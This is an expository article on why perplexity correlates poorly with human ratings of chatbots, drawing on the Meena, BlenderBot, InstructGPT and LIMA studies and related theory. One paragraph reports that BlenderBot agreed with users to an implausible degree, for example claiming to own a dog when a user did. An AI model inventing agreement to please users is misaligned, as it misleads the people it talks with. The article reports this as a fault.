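Under these conditions, a better predictor should usually give better replies, because sampling draws on the same probabilities that perplexity measures. When a model gives probability to absurd tokens, it has less left for the tokens that people really write, which raises its perplexity. It also samples absurd tokens more often in its replies. Suppose that at every step a model gives 2% of its probability to tokens that would ruin the reply. A sampled reply of 20 tokens then has a 0.98²⁰, or 67%, chance of avoiding them all. If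 better training cuts the 2% to 1% and spreads the difference over the other tokens in proportion to their probabilities, the chance rises to 82%. Perplexity falls only from 10.3 to 10.2, because the tokens in the test text become just 0.99/0.98 times as probable.

The example shows that a tiny improvement in perplexity can go with a large gain in sensibleness, but it doesn't have to. A model could also go from 10.3 to 10.2 by predicting punctuation and greetings a little better, which raters would not notice. In practice, more training and larger networks tend to improve many predictions at once. This fits the Meena transcripts, in which self-contradictory replies such as "I like pizza, but I don't like it" were common in the versions with worse perplexity and much rarer in the best one.

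Adiwardana and colleagues also explain how low perplexity could make replies more specific. A high temperature makes a model choose rare tokens more often, including useful ones, such as the name of a relevant film or player, and wrong ones. A model that makes fewer mistakes can run at a higher temperature before its replies stop making sense. This is plausible, but the comparison of the eight versions was not a test of it, because all eight ran at a temperature of 0.88.

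The comparison also cannot separate perplexity from everything else that improves as a network grows and trains for longer. A half-trained model has worse perplexity than a fully trained one, but it is also worse at grammar, following the conversation and recalling facts, so any other measure of training progress might have tracked SSA about as well. The result therefore justifies using perplexity as an indicator for models that improve through greater size or longer training. It is weaker evidence that lowering perplexity by a very different method would have the same effect on ratings.

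### Better replies at the same perplexity

Adiwardana and colleagues then changed only how the trained model produced replies. These changes could not affect its perplexity, which stayed at 10.2.

Choosing among 20 samples gave the largest gain, 10 points of SSA. The next change was to sample from only the 40 most probable tokens (top-k sampling) at a temperature of 1, instead of from the whole vocabulary. This raised SSA from 72% to 74% in both the static and the interactive test.

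The last improvement dealt with repetition. In about a third of its conversations, Meena (base) began to repeat itself towards the end. It told one volunteer a joke about a scarecrow who won an award for being "outstanding in his field", then reused the punchline in jokes about a chicken and a mouse. Neither perplexity nor the static test could have revealed this fault, because both use contexts that contain none of the model's own earlier replies. The researchers wrote a rule that discards any candidate reply sharing a long sequence of words with an earlier turn, and SSA rose from 74% to 79%.

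Top-k sampling and the repetition rule together closed half of the 14-point gap between Meena (base) and people. Some of the gain may have other causes, since the full version also had a filter for offensive replies and Google employees may have held its conversations. Even so, gains this large show how much the correlation depends on keeping the decoding procedure fixed. If Google had plotted the best model once for each decoding method, the points would all have been at a perplexity of 10.2, with ratings from the low sixties to 79%.

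Roller and colleagues list several studies in which changing the generation method strongly affected human ratings but changed perplexity little or not at all. These include the Meena study and See and colleagues' work on repetition in Persona-Chat.

### Why the most probable reply is often a bad one

Meena did better with 20 candidate replies than with one, but with 400 its replies were less sensible than with 20 and hardly more specific. Adiwardana and colleagues do not explain the drop. A likely reason is that choosing the most probable of 20 samples mainly removes those containing an absurd token, whereas choosing from 400 comes closer to the most probable reply the model could give.

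They give examples of such replies to the question "Why do you like the ocean?" Beam search, which looks for the most probable reply, ranked "Why don't you like the ocean?" first. The rest of its top ten were two more versions of that question and seven variations on "I don't like the ocean, I love it." Only one of the ten gives a reason for liking the ocean, which is that it is beautiful.

Random sampling from a model of the same design produced replies with much lower scores but much more content. One speaker loves snorkelling and has moved to Hawaii to study marine biology, another goes to the ocean for the smell, and a third grew up in the desert and had never seen flowing water. Not all the replies are good. One speaker says the best thing about the ocean is that there isn't anything in it, and another says they don't like the beach.

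The most probable sampled reply scored −12.98, and the least probable beam-search reply scored −3.31. Only the direction of this difference is reliable. The scores are supposed to be average log-probabilities per token, but picking uniformly at random among 8,000 tokens would average about −9, so the sampled replies' scores must have been scaled in some other way.

The observation goes back to Holtzman, Buys and colleagues (2019), in *The Curious Case of Neural Text Degeneration*. Other researchers had already complained that searching for probable text made it dull, but Holtzman and colleagues measured the effect in detail. They gave a version of GPT-2 with 762 million parameters the openings of 5,000 web pages and had it continue them, using a range of decoding methods. They then computed the perplexity of the resulting text, rather than of recorded text, under GPT-2 itself:

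| Source of the text | Perplexity of the text | Passages ending in a loop (%) | HUSE |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 12.38 | 0.28 | – |
| Greedy decoding | 1.50 | 73.66 | – |
| Beam search (16 partial texts) | 1.48 | 28.94 | – |
| Top-k, *k* = 40, temperature 0.7 | 3.48 | 8.86 | 0.08 |
| Top-k, *k* = 40 | 6.88 | 0.78 | 0.19 |
| Top-k, *k* = 640 | 13.82 | 0.28 | 0.94 |
| Nucleus sampling, *p* = 0.95 | 13.13 | 0.36 | 0.97 |
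| Plain sampling | 22.73 | 0.22 | 0.67 |

Holtzman and colleagues introduced nucleus sampling, which resembles top-k sampling but lets the number of tokens vary by keeping the smallest set whose probabilities add up to at least *p*. HUSE measures how hard it is to tell the model's texts from human ones, so higher scores are better. It uses human ratings of how typical each text seems and the probability that the model gives each text.

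GPT-2 assigns human text a far lower probability than the output of greedy decoding or beam search. A phrase also becomes more probable each time it occurs, so a decoder that always follows the highest probabilities can get stuck in a loop. Holtzman and colleagues suggest that people avoid stating the obvious, and so seldom choose the most predictable next word many times in a row. If so, larger models trained in the same way are unlikely to solve the problem, because a model that predicts human text well will still give the obvious continuation the highest probability.

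Plain sampling fails for the opposite reason, because it draws too many unlikely tokens. In one continuation, GPT-2 invented a species called the "umidauda". Sample-and-rank avoids both problems reasonably well because it picks the most probable reply from only 20 random samples.

Every machine-written text in the table came from one model, with one perplexity on recorded text, yet HUSE ranged from 0.08 to 0.97. But HUSE isn't purely a human rating, and it measures variety as well as quality. Measuring variety probably explains why top-k sampling with *k* = 40 did badly here although it improved Meena's SSA. SSA raters judge each reply separately, so giving similar replies to different people doesn't lower a chatbot's score.

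### Chatbots without a comparable perplexity

The chart of Meena's perplexity and SSA shows its eight versions as points, but shows Mitsuku and Cleverbot only as horizontal lines at their SSA scores. These two chatbots have no perplexity to plot, because neither hand-written rules nor stored lines give a probability for each token of a recorded reply. The point where Mitsuku's line crosses the trend is therefore not a measure of its perplexity. Even if XiaoIce's developers could extract token probabilities from one of its components, they would be for different text in a different language.

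DialoGPT is a neural model and does have a perplexity, but it can't be compared directly with Meena's because the two models have different vocabularies. The same problem arises between Google's own models, since LaMDA's vocabulary of 32,000 tokens is four times as large as Meena's. An evaluator could correct for this by dividing the total log-probability of the test text by its number of words instead of its number of tokens. The choice of test text would still matter, because each model would have an advantage on text from its own training source, which for Meena was social media conversations.

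Roller and colleagues, at Facebook, therefore describe the Meena result as a correlation "within the same model class". Adewumi, Liwicki and Liwicki (2022) omit this limit in their survey, *State-of-the-art in Open-domain Conversational AI*, and write that perplexity correlates with SSA. They later note that models with the same perplexity may give different results under different decoding algorithms.

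### Few models and a wide range of quality

Even within one family of models, R² can make a metric look more useful than it is. R² compares the scatter around the line with the overall spread of the scores, so including some poor models raises it by widening that spread. Suppose SSA scores scatter around the line with a standard deviation of 2 points, which is how much repeated static tests of Meena (base) varied. If the scores predicted by the line have a standard deviation of 7 points, R² is 49/(49 + 4), or 0.92. If a developer compares only good models, whose predicted scores have a standard deviation of 2 points, R² drops to 4/(4 + 4), or 0.5. Perplexity predicts each score as accurately as before, but the differences between the models are now no larger than the noise.

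Translation research shows that a few outliers can produce a high correlation between a metric and human ratings. *Tangled up in BLEU* (Mathur, Baldwin and Cohn, 2020) re-examined a 2019 competition in which both automatic metrics and people scored translation systems. It recalculated the correlations without outliers, the systems that people had rated far above or below the rest. Across the 22 systems translating from English to German, a metric called YiSi-2 had a Pearson correlation of 0.92 with the human ratings. Without two outliers, one of them a very bad system, the correlation was −0.01. The metric accounted for 85% of the variation in ratings (R²) across all 22 systems, but almost none across the remaining 20.

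BLEU was less affected, but its correlation for English to Kazakh still fell from 0.85 to 0.58, which halves R². Outliers can also make a good metric look worse than it is. For Gujarati to English, BLEU's correlation rose from 0.83 to 0.97 after Mathur and colleagues removed a system whose BLEU score was too high.

BLEU's correlation with human ratings was almost arbitrary within small groups of similar systems. It was 1 among the German-to-English systems that raters placed second to fifth, but −1 among the top four, even though the two groups share three systems. Mathur and colleagues attribute much of this to noise rather than a fault in the metric. When four systems are about equally good, even the human ranking is partly due to chance.

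Adiwardana and colleagues report R² only for all versions together, so it isn't clear how much the weakest ones contributed. They deliberately varied training time and network size, which tends to produce a wide range of quality. This doesn't make the correlation false, and the Meena chart may contain no outlier as extreme as the German one. But the R² of 0.93 describes how well perplexity separates poor versions from good ones, while developers usually have to choose between versions that are closer in quality. After the same number of training steps, Google's largest standard Transformer had a perplexity of 10.7 and the Evolved Transformer had 10.2. The correlation suggests that the second model is better, but cannot establish that people would notice the difference. In translation, Mathur and colleagues found that when BLEU rose by 1 or 2 points, the gain most papers report, human judges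 saw a real improvement only about half the time.

A team that keeps its data, vocabulary and decoding fixed can therefore sensibly use perplexity to follow a model's progress and to discard weak versions before paying raters. Perplexity cannot show which of two decoding procedures works better for the same model, or whether Meena is better than Mitsuku, and it may not be reliable for judging small differences even between closely related models. Thoppilan and colleagues, in later work at Google, list perplexity with BLEU and F1 among metrics that may not correlate well with human judgement, and they used human raters to compare their models.

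## BlenderBot compared with Meena

Facebook released BlenderBot three months after Google announced Meena. Roller and colleagues, who built BlenderBot, attributed much of its success with raters to a decoding rule that does not affect perplexity. They also found that their largest model, which had the lowest perplexity, did no better with raters than a smaller one. Both findings depend on ACUTE-Eval, a rating method with its own weaknesses.

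### How ACUTE-Eval works

ACUTE-Eval is a pairwise comparison of whole conversations that Li, Weston and Roller introduced in *ACUTE-EVAL* (2019). The evaluator first collects conversations with each of the two chatbots, typically 100. A rater then sees one conversation from each chatbot side by side. The chatbots' messages appear in two different colours and their partners' messages in grey, because the rater should judge only the chatbots. The rater answers one question by picking a chatbot and, ideally, gives a short reason. For engagingness, the question is "Who would you prefer to talk to for a long conversation?" For humanness, it is "Which speaker sounds more human?" The evaluator counts the wins across many judgements and uses a binomial test to calculate how often a split at least as uneven would occur if raters had no preference.

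Each rater judges only a few pairs of conversations. The first pair is a hidden check that compares a conversation between two people with one involving a weak chatbot. Li and colleagues discard the judgements of anyone who does not prefer the person to the chatbot, or who never gives a reason.

ACUTE-Eval tested 13 question wordings for four qualities on about 20 raters each, and for each quality kept a wording on which most raters gave the same answer. The chosen engagingness question reached 87.5% agreement, compared with 82.5% for asking which speaker was "more engaging to talk to". With 20 raters, that is a difference of one person. The widest gap for any quality was between 86.7% and 69.6%, and even that could easily be chance. All the raters for a task also saw the same hand-picked pair of conversations. The experiment may have removed a confusing wording or two, but it is weak evidence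 that the chosen wordings are the best.

Because ACUTE-Eval needs only the text of conversations, a laboratory can compare its chatbot with one that it cannot run. Li and colleagues had new raters compare stored conversations from ConvAI2. Lost in Conversation beat Hugging Face 54 to 46, the same order as in the competition. Facebook could likewise compare BlenderBot with Meena, which Google had not released, by using the roughly 100 Meena conversations Google had published. The sample was incomplete because Google had withheld some toxic conversations. The chatbots also had different kinds of partners, since Meena talked with Google employees and BlenderBot with crowd workers.

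Self-chat also saves the cost of human partners. Li and colleagues compared seven chatbots using self-chat and conversations with people, and both methods ranked six of them in the same order. The exception was Hugging Face's chatbot, which ranked fourth in conversations with people but last in self-chat, where Lost in Conversation beat it 81 to 19. It soon produced unnatural, degenerate text when talking to itself. *Human Evaluation of Conversations is an Open Problem* (Smith, Hsu and colleagues, 2022) also advises some scepticism about self-chat, because no person steers the conversation. Roller and colleagues used self-chat to choose their settings, with about 140 judgements per comparison, and collected conversations with people for the final tests.

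### The minimum reply length

BlenderBot comes in three sizes, with 90 million, 2.7 billion and 9.4 billion parameters. The middle one roughly copies Meena's design. Facebook first trained the models on 1.5 billion Reddit comments, then fine-tuned them (trained them further) on much smaller collections of conversations between paid workers. One of these was the ConvAI2 data, and the others were meant to teach empathy, the use of knowledge, and a mixture of all three skills.

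For the final tests, crowd workers had 100 conversations with each version. They opened with "Hi!" and went on for at least 14 turns, counting both sides. The table gives the percentage of judgements that favoured BlenderBot, with perplexity averaged over the four fine-tuning collections:

| Version of BlenderBot | Perplexity | Engagingness against Meena | Humanness against Meena | Engagingness against people |
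|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2.7 billion | 8.98 | 75 | 65 | 49 |
| 2.7 billion, no minimum length | 8.98 | 50 | 46 | 21 |
| 2.7 billion, before fine-tuning | 11.98 | 50 | 54 | 44 |
| 2.7 billion, retrieve-and-refine | 9.78 | 70 | 65 | 46 |
| 2.7 billion, trained against stock phrases | – | 64 | 70 | 48 |
| 2.7 billion, with Wikipedia | – | 61 | 59 | 47 |
| 9.4 billion | 8.59 | 67 | 66 | 45 |

(The figures for the model before fine-tuning come from the 2021 version of the paper, in which Roller and colleagues corrected several of them.)

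The 2.7-billion-parameter BlenderBot beat Meena 75 to 25 on engagingness and 65 to 35 on humanness, both with p < 0.01. Without the minimum reply length, the same trained model tied with Meena on engagingness and did slightly worse on humanness.

A reply ends when the decoder chooses a special end token, and BlenderBot's minimum-length rule blocks this token until the reply has 20 others. The rule matters because BlenderBot uses beam search, which looks for the most probable reply and so tends to produce short ones. If every token has a probability of 0.6, a reply of five tokens has a total probability of 0.08 and one of 20 tokens has 0.00004. Without the rule, the search therefore favours "I don't know" over a longer, more informative answer.

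Roller and colleagues tested several minimum response lengths in self-chat, each against the same model without a minimum. A minimum of five tokens made no clear difference (52 to 48), ten tokens won 68 to 32, and 20 tokens won 83 to 17. They also trained a classifier to predict the length of a person's next message and used its prediction as the minimum. This produced more natural variation in length and won 81 to 19, but they kept the fixed minimum because it was simpler. All these versions have the same perplexity, 8.98.

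Once beam search had a minimum reply length, the choice between searching and sampling mattered little. In self-chat, top-k sampling tied with the improved beam search, and Meena's method, sample-and-rank, beat it 52 to 48, which is not a statistically significant difference. Searching for probable text therefore does not have to produce the dull replies that beam search gave in the Meena study.

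Perplexity and human ratings disagree even more when the model is compared with people. Before fine-tuning, the model had a perplexity of 11.98, and raters preferred it to people in 44% of judgements. Fine-tuning lowered perplexity to 8.98, but without the minimum response length, raters preferred the model in only 21% of judgements. Roller and colleagues do not list the decoding settings for every comparison, but the earlier model apparently had the minimum. If so, removing it more than cancelled the benefit of a 25% reduction in perplexity.

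### The larger model

Changing the decoding shows that perplexity is an incomplete measure, but the Meena result assumed a fixed decoding procedure. Comparing BlenderBot's two larger models is a fairer test of that result, because they share their training data, vocabulary and decoding, and differ mainly in size. The 9.4-billion-parameter model had lower perplexity than the smaller one on all four fine-tuning collections, averaging 8.59 against 8.98. On engagingness, however, it beat Meena 67 to 33, compared with 75 to 25 for the smaller model, and it lost to the smaller model 44 to 56.

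Roller and colleagues do not report the number of judgements behind the 44 to 56 result or a significance test for it. They describe another 56 to 44 result in the same paper as not significant. The pattern of results they mark as significant suggests that most of their comparisons had between 100 and 170 judgements. With 140 judgements, a split at least as uneven as 56 to 44 would occur by chance about one time in five, and about 280 would be needed for it to be significant at the usual 5% level. The gap between 67% and 75% against Meena could also be due to chance.

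The larger model also did worse against people (45% compared with 49%), the third result in which it scored lower than the smaller model. However, each model's 100 conversations were presumably used in all its comparisons, so the three results are not independent. An unlucky batch for the larger model would have lowered all its scores. The two models were practically equal on humanness.

The reversal is therefore weak evidence that the larger model is less engaging, and better evidence that more than tripling the model's size, which reduced perplexity by 4%, brought no improvement large enough for this test to detect. Roller and colleagues conclude only that the larger model has no clear advantage. This is compatible with the Meena correlation, which covered a much wider range of quality, but it is a warning to developers who would pay for the larger model because of its lower perplexity.

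A different design, which Roller and colleagues call retrieve-and-refine, had higher perplexity and, under some conditions, better ratings. One model selects a human-written reply from a stored collection, and a second model receives this suggestion with the conversation and writes its own reply. The second model can use the suggestion or ignore it. To keep it from ignoring every suggestion, the researchers replaced half of the suggestions during training with the person's actual reply. The design raised the average perplexity of the 2.7-billion-parameter model from 8.98 to 9.78, probably because a stored reply is usually a poor guide to what a particular person said next.

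The researchers ran the clearest comparison on the smallest model, where perplexity rose only from 13.76 to 14.16. Without a minimum length, raters found retrieve-and-refine significantly more engaging than the ordinary model (p < 0.001). With a minimum of 20 tokens for both, retrieve-and-refine led by only 56 to 44, a difference that was again not significant. Roller and colleagues suggest that raters may have preferred retrieve-and-refine in the first case because it wrote longer replies.

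### Whether raters reward length

Reply length may also explain BlenderBot's win over Meena. BlenderBot's replies averaged 21.3 tokens with the minimum length and 9.5 without it, while Meena's averaged 10.4. When the two chatbots wrote replies of about the same length, raters were evenly divided on which was more engaging. Smith and colleagues note that comparing whole conversations is particularly good at detecting overall patterns such as average reply length.

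Roller and colleagues also tested a version of DialoGPT with 345 million parameters, and raters preferred it to Meena in 24% of judgements on engagingness and 27% on humanness. When its replies had to be at least 20 tokens long, these figures rose to 45% and 47%, neither significantly different from a tie. In Google's earlier test, Meena had scored far higher on SSA than a larger DialoGPT model. Either the longer replies fixed most of DialoGPT's problems, or the raters in Facebook's test gave considerable credit for length itself.

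More recent chatbots show a similar pattern. *Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards* (Chen, Zheng and Zhu, 2026) analysed 29,347 replies from 21 language models, which 1,396 people had rated from 1 to 100 in late 2023. Of the twelve features measured, length had the strongest association with the ratings. Among replies to the same prompt, and after controlling for which model wrote them, replies one standard deviation longer were rated 5.56 points higher. Raters also perceived longer replies as more factual and informative, although this impression was almost unrelated to the density of numbers and names in a reply. The study did not vary length experimentally, so longer replies may also have been better in ways it did not measure.

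A preference for longer replies can be perfectly sensible. People in Google's conversations with each other averaged 18.0 tokens per message, so the minimum brought BlenderBot closer to a normal human length. A chatbot that answers every message in half a dozen words seems bored. The people talking to BlenderBot also wrote more when it did, 16.3 tokens per message compared with 11.3 without the minimum, and Roller and colleagues take this as a sign of interest. (It could also be imitation, since people tend to match the length of the messages they receive.)

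Roller and colleagues write that replies can also be too long, making a chatbot seem to waffle and not listen. Their test offers little support for an upper limit. Evaluators preferred a minimum of 40 tokens to no minimum by 82 to 18, nearly the same result as for a minimum of 20 tokens. Roller and colleagues did not compare the two minimums directly. Perhaps a person reading a stored conversation is more patient with a long-winded chatbot than a person who has to answer it.

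The test would have been fairer if Facebook could have applied a minimum length to Meena too, but it had only the published conversations. Facebook also chose BlenderBot's settings by asking raters in self-chat the same engagingness question that decided the final comparison. Google had tuned Meena's decoding for SSA. Each chatbot was thus at its best on the measure its own developers had optimised, and Meena did come closer to BlenderBot on humanness than on engagingness. (Facebook AI's *A state-of-the-art open source chatbot* (2020), the announcement of BlenderBot, puts its humanness result at 67%, a figure that appears nowhere among the humanness results in the paper.)

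### The near-tie with human conversations

Roller and colleagues also compared BlenderBot's conversations with conversations between Google employees. Raters preferred BlenderBot on engagingness in 49% of judgements and the employees in 51%. Against the same employee conversations, raters preferred Meena in only 28% of judgements.

Roller and colleagues write that they are "nowhere near as close" to solving open-domain conversation as this result would indicate. The result is also imprecise, since 49% of 140 judgements is compatible with a true preference between about 41% and 57%. Even the 90-million-parameter model, about a thirtieth of Meena's size, did not lose to people by a statistically significant margin (42 to 58). But Roller and colleagues' main objection is that the test could not reveal the faults they knew BlenderBot had.

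BlenderBot can read at most the last 128 tokens of a conversation. At the average message length, that is about seven messages, so by the end of a 14-turn chat it can no longer read the first half. It would also remember nothing if the user came back the next day. To look for signs of decline in longer conversations, Roller and colleagues collected 100 conversations of 28 turns and had raters compare the second halves with ordinary short conversations. They found no significant difference. However, the raters could not notice contradictions between the two halves, because they read only the second. Showing them the whole conversation would solve this, but they would have much more to read.

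The topics were also shallow. Conversations that open with "Hi!" and have no set subject are mostly two strangers getting acquainted, and BlenderBot tends to change the subject before anyone can go deeper. Factual errors were therefore rare in the crowd workers' conversations, although the researchers could provoke them easily. When they brought up Amon Tobin, a Brazilian electronic musician, BlenderBot described him as an American singer. A version that looks things up in Wikipedia got him right, but raters found it no more engaging than the ordinary version when each was compared with human conversations. They preferred it to Meena 61% of the time, compared with 75% for the ordinary version. Roller and colleagues think this is because the conversations seldom called for knowledge and this version sometimes used facts wrongly or unnecessarily.

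In another conversation, one of the researchers told BlenderBot that horses go to "Hayvard". BlenderBot could explain what hay, horses and Harvard were, but when asked what Hayvard was, it said Hayvard was in Cambridge. Few people who are just getting acquainted would test a partner this way.

Raters also could not notice repetition across conversations. In its 100 chats, BlenderBot used the phrase "do you have" 110 times, while people used it 6 times in the same number of messages. BlenderBot also used "lot of fun" 39 times and "have any hobbies" 34 times, while people used neither phrase. A question about hobbies seems ordinary in a single conversation, but someone who talked to BlenderBot every day would soon come to expect it.

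To reduce this, Roller and colleagues trained a version using unlikelihood training, which adds a penalty for phrases that the model uses more often than people do. The count for "do you have" fell to 60. This version had the best humanness score against Meena, 70%, but its engagingness score was 64%, below the 75% of the version that kept its stock phrases. The researchers suspect that the benefit would show only in longer or repeated conversations.

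BlenderBot also agreed with users to an implausible degree. If a user mentioned having a dog, BlenderBot often claimed to have one too and to love walking it. This can seem friendly in a short chat, and neither of the two questions gives raters a reason to penalise it.

The result also depended on which human conversations BlenderBot was compared with. The Google employees were colleagues who may have known each other, and their conversations were often lively. Roller and colleagues repeated the comparison using conversations between crowd workers who had never met. This time raters preferred BlenderBot by 56 to 44, but the difference was again not significant. When raters compared the two sets of human conversations directly, they preferred the employees' by 56 to 44 on engagingness and 59 to 41 on humanness.

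## Lower perplexity without better text

BlenderBot's two larger models differed in perplexity by only 4%, too little to show how far perplexity can diverge from quality. *A note on the evaluation of generative models* (Theis, van den Oord and Bethge, 2015) uses a few lines of algebra to show that the two can diverge very far. The paper makes this argument about models that generate images and credits it to a paper by van den Oord and Dambre, but the argument also applies to chatbots.

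Suppose that a chatbot picks one of two sources at random before every reply. In 1% of cases it takes the whole reply from a good language model, and in the other 99% it strings together random tokens. Users would find it useless. The probability it gives to a reply that a person wrote is

P(reply) = 0.01 × P_good(reply) + 0.99 × P_noise(reply)

The second term cannot be negative, so the total is at least a hundredth of the probability under the good model alone. The log-probability of the reply so falls by at most ln 100 (about 4.6), however long the reply is. Perplexity averages that loss over all the tokens. If replies have 20 tokens and the good model has Meena's perplexity of 10.2, the mixture's perplexity is at most 10.2 × 100^(1/20) = 12.8. Ranked by perplexity, the mixture would beat a chatbot that usually makes sense but has a perplexity of 13.

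The test doesn't detect the noise because the evaluator feeds the model a person's words. Suppose the noise is spread evenly over 8,000 tokens and the good model gives each human token a probability of about 0.1. After the first human token, the probability that the reply comes from the good model rises from 1% to 89%, and after the second it is above 99.9%. From then on, the mixture predicts about as well as the good model. In a real conversation, the model generates those first tokens itself, so a reply that starts as noise stays that way.

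The bound of 12.8 assumes that the chatbot chooses its source once per reply. If it chose at every token, its perplexity in this example would be about 900. The bound also depends on reply length: it is 25.6 for five-token replies and 10.4 for 200-token replies. Nobody would build such a chatbot, since training for lower perplexity would soon remove the noise. The argument shows that a chatbot with a good perplexity score can still produce poor text, but not how often this happens.

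Theis and colleagues also describe the reverse case, a model that reproduces stored training images. Its output looks perfect, but it gives new images a very low probability. An earlier study had found that image models with better likelihoods fooled people more often, but Theis and colleagues warned that the correlation might disappear with a different set of models. *On the Discrepancy between Density Estimation and Sequence Generation* (2020) found that this happened in machine translation, where log-likelihood and BLEU ranked three sizes of ordinary Transformer identically but did not correlate across different families of model. All eight versions of Meena belonged to one family, so their results can't show whether perplexity tracks human ratings across families.

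### Instruction-tuned models

Perplexity and quality also diverged in practice when developers began to turn language models into assistants, partly through instruction tuning, or further training on example requests with good answers. Papers on this stage usually report validation loss, the logarithm of perplexity on held-out text.

*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT. The researchers trained OpenAI's GPT-3 on about 13,000 prompts with answers written by paid contractors, for 16 epochs, or passes through the data. Validation loss began to worsen after the first epoch, but further epochs still improved human preference ratings and the score from a reward model trained on such preferences. The researchers therefore chose their fine-tuned model by the reward model's score. The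 sentence reporting these results gives no figures, so the size of either change is unknown.

The paper's best-known result is that raters preferred InstructGPT to GPT-3 in 85% of comparisons, or 71% when GPT-3 had a few examples in its prompt. Those figures are for the finished system, which had also gone through reinforcement learning against the reward model, so they do not measure what the extra epochs added.

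In *LIMA*, Zhou and colleagues (2023) saw the same pattern when they tuned a model with 65 billion parameters on only 1,000 examples. As training went on, the model's answers improved while its perplexity rose on 2,000 held-out examples from Stack Exchange, a group of question-and-answer websites. Models with 7 and 30 billion parameters behaved similarly. However, ChatGPT graded the answers' helpfulness, from 1 to 6, and its instructions tied the top grade to headings, bullet points or numbered lists, so part of the improvement may just be the model learning a layout. The researchers first noticed the pattern by reading the answers themselves, and they ended up choosing among saved versions of the model by hand, using 50 examples.

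Overconfidence probably explains part of the rise in perplexity. A model trained many times on the same answers assigns very little probability to other wordings. If the probability of one in every 20 tokens in the human reply drops from 0.01 to 0.0001 and the rest stay the same, perplexity rises by 26%. Users might not notice, because the model would seldom have chosen those tokens anyway.

Later papers on maths and programming disagree on whether developers should worry about overfitting. *AceReason-Nemotron 1.1* (2025) reports that test accuracy kept rising until the fifth or sixth epoch, and suggests that a little overfitting helps with long chains of reasoning. In *Don't Repeat Yourself* (2026), validation loss on programming problems rose from 0.389 at the second epoch, its lowest point, to 0.444 at the third, and the third-epoch model performed worst of the three. The models were scored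 on whether any of 100 attempts solved the problem, which puts overconfident models at a disadvantage because they don't try different approaches.

*Quagmires in SFT-RL Post-Training* (2025) may explain why both can be right. Training for more epochs raised a model's immediate scores and its validation loss, but models with a high loss gained less from later reinforcement learning. Validation loss therefore helped predict how much a model could still improve, even though it was a poor measure of current performance.

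### Why tuning towards preferred replies raises perplexity

Even without overfitting, a model tuned to give the replies people like should get worse at predicting the replies people write. Yuan, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Are Human-Aligned Models Models of Humans?*, work this out for the usual kind of preference training, which raises a reward while penalising the model for moving far from its starting point. The best possible result of such training is

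P_new(reply) ∝ P_old(reply) × exp(reward / β)

where β sets the strength of the penalty. If the old model matched human replies exactly, any reward that favours some replies over others must move the new one away from them.

For example, suppose that 80% of people asked about their weekend say "fine, thanks" and 20% tell a short story, and that raters like the story better. A model that matches these shares has a perplexity of 1.65, counting each reply as a single token. If the reward multiplies the odds of the story by 16, the new model tells the story 80% of the time, and its perplexity on what people really say rises to 3.79. Raters would prefer the new model despite its much higher perplexity.

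Yuan and colleagues trained two models, of 7 and 8 billion parameters, on answers from Reddit and Stack Exchange, where people had written the answers and voted on them. Training either counted all answers to a question equally or gave popular ones more weight. With the strongest weighting, unseen human answers became less probable in all four combinations of model and website. The same happened when the researchers favoured unpopular answers instead, and in all 40 runs with randomly shuffled weights. The drop in probability came from weighting some human answers above others, regardless of which ones got more weight.

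The measured improvement was also in probabilities. The weighted models gave popular answers more probability relative to unpopular ones, but nobody rated the text they wrote. The experiment therefore supports the claim that preference training raises perplexity, but the idea that it produces text people like remains an untested assumption.

Binz, Akata and colleagues (2026), in *Post-training makes large language models less human-like*, found the same effect in finished models. They collected 25.9 million responses from 208,021 participants in psychology experiments and computed how probable each response was under a range of models. The pretrained version predicted the responses better than its instruction-tuned counterpart in almost every comparison. The average gap was small, 0.11 standard deviations, but within the Qwen family it grew from 0.02 in the second generation to 0.16 in a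 recent one. Most of the responses were choices, such as pressing a key to say whether "seaplane" is a word, so they are only indirect evidence about conversation.

This makes perplexity hard to use on current chatbots, since nearly all of them have had such training. *From Raw Corpora to Domain Benchmarks* (2025) compared six pretrained models and their chat versions on knowledge of economics. Ranking the pretrained models by perplexity gave much the same order as a separate test, but perplexity gave no reliable signal for the chat versions.

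A model can also get worse at its task as its perplexity on human text falls. In *Where Do Test-Time Scaling and Training Fall Short in Individual Stance Prediction?* (2026), models had to predict which position a particular person would take. One epoch of training on real comments cut the loss per token from 4.35 to 2.51, equivalent to a fall in perplexity from 77 to 12. The trained models predicted the right position 19.5% of the time, compared with 27.8% for the model without this training. Some of the trained models rambled until they hit the length limit without naming a position.

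### Confidence and accuracy

*Perplexity Cannot Always Tell Right from Wrong* (Veličković, Barbero and colleagues, 2026) proves that a model can make a mistake that hardly shows in its perplexity. The proof concerns a copying task, in which the model reads a string of zeros and ones and has to repeat it. The theorem applies to decoder-only Transformers, the design behind most current chatbots. It assumes greedy decoding and requires the numbers encoding each token's position to stay within a bounded range, as they do in most such models.

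Suppose such a model correctly copies every prefix of some infinite bit string, always giving the right bit a probability of at least 1 − γ, where γ is below one half. Then, for any ε > 0 and every sufficiently large length, there is another string of that length that the model copies wrongly, even though its log-perplexity on that string is at most −ln(1 − γ) + ε. If the model is completely certain of every bit of the first string, its perplexity on these other strings approaches 1, the best possible score, as the length grows.

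The proof uses the string that the model copies correctly, with one bit flipped. An earlier theorem by Pasten and colleagues shows that changing one symbol in a long enough input hardly changes this kind of model's output probabilities. The model therefore still writes the original string and gets the flipped bit wrong. That error adds only a limited amount to the total log loss, so its effect on the average shrinks toward zero as the string gets longer.

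With 1,000 bits and a confidence of 0.99, the perplexity is 1.010 on the string the model copies correctly. If it gives the flipped bit a probability of 0.01, the perplexity on the other string is 1.015. In a string of only 20 bits the same error would raise it to 1.27, which anyone would notice. The theorem is thus a bigger worry for long documents than for small talk. (Veličković and colleagues compute each probability after the model's own output, not after the correct text as in the standard test, but the averaging works in the same way.)

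Their second argument needs no long strings. Imagine a model that answers yes-or-no questions, always with the same confidence *c*, and is right in a share *a* of cases. The logarithm of its perplexity is

−a × ln(c) − (1 − a) × ln(1 − c)

Different pairs of accuracy and confidence can give the same value, and joining them up on a chart gives an equal-perplexity curve. A model that is 90% accurate but only 60% confident ties with one that is 79.7% accurate and 90% confident:

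| Accuracy | Confidence | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 60% | 1.74 |
| 79.7% | 90% | 1.74 |
| 85% | 90% | 1.54 |
| 92% | 99.99% | 2.09 |

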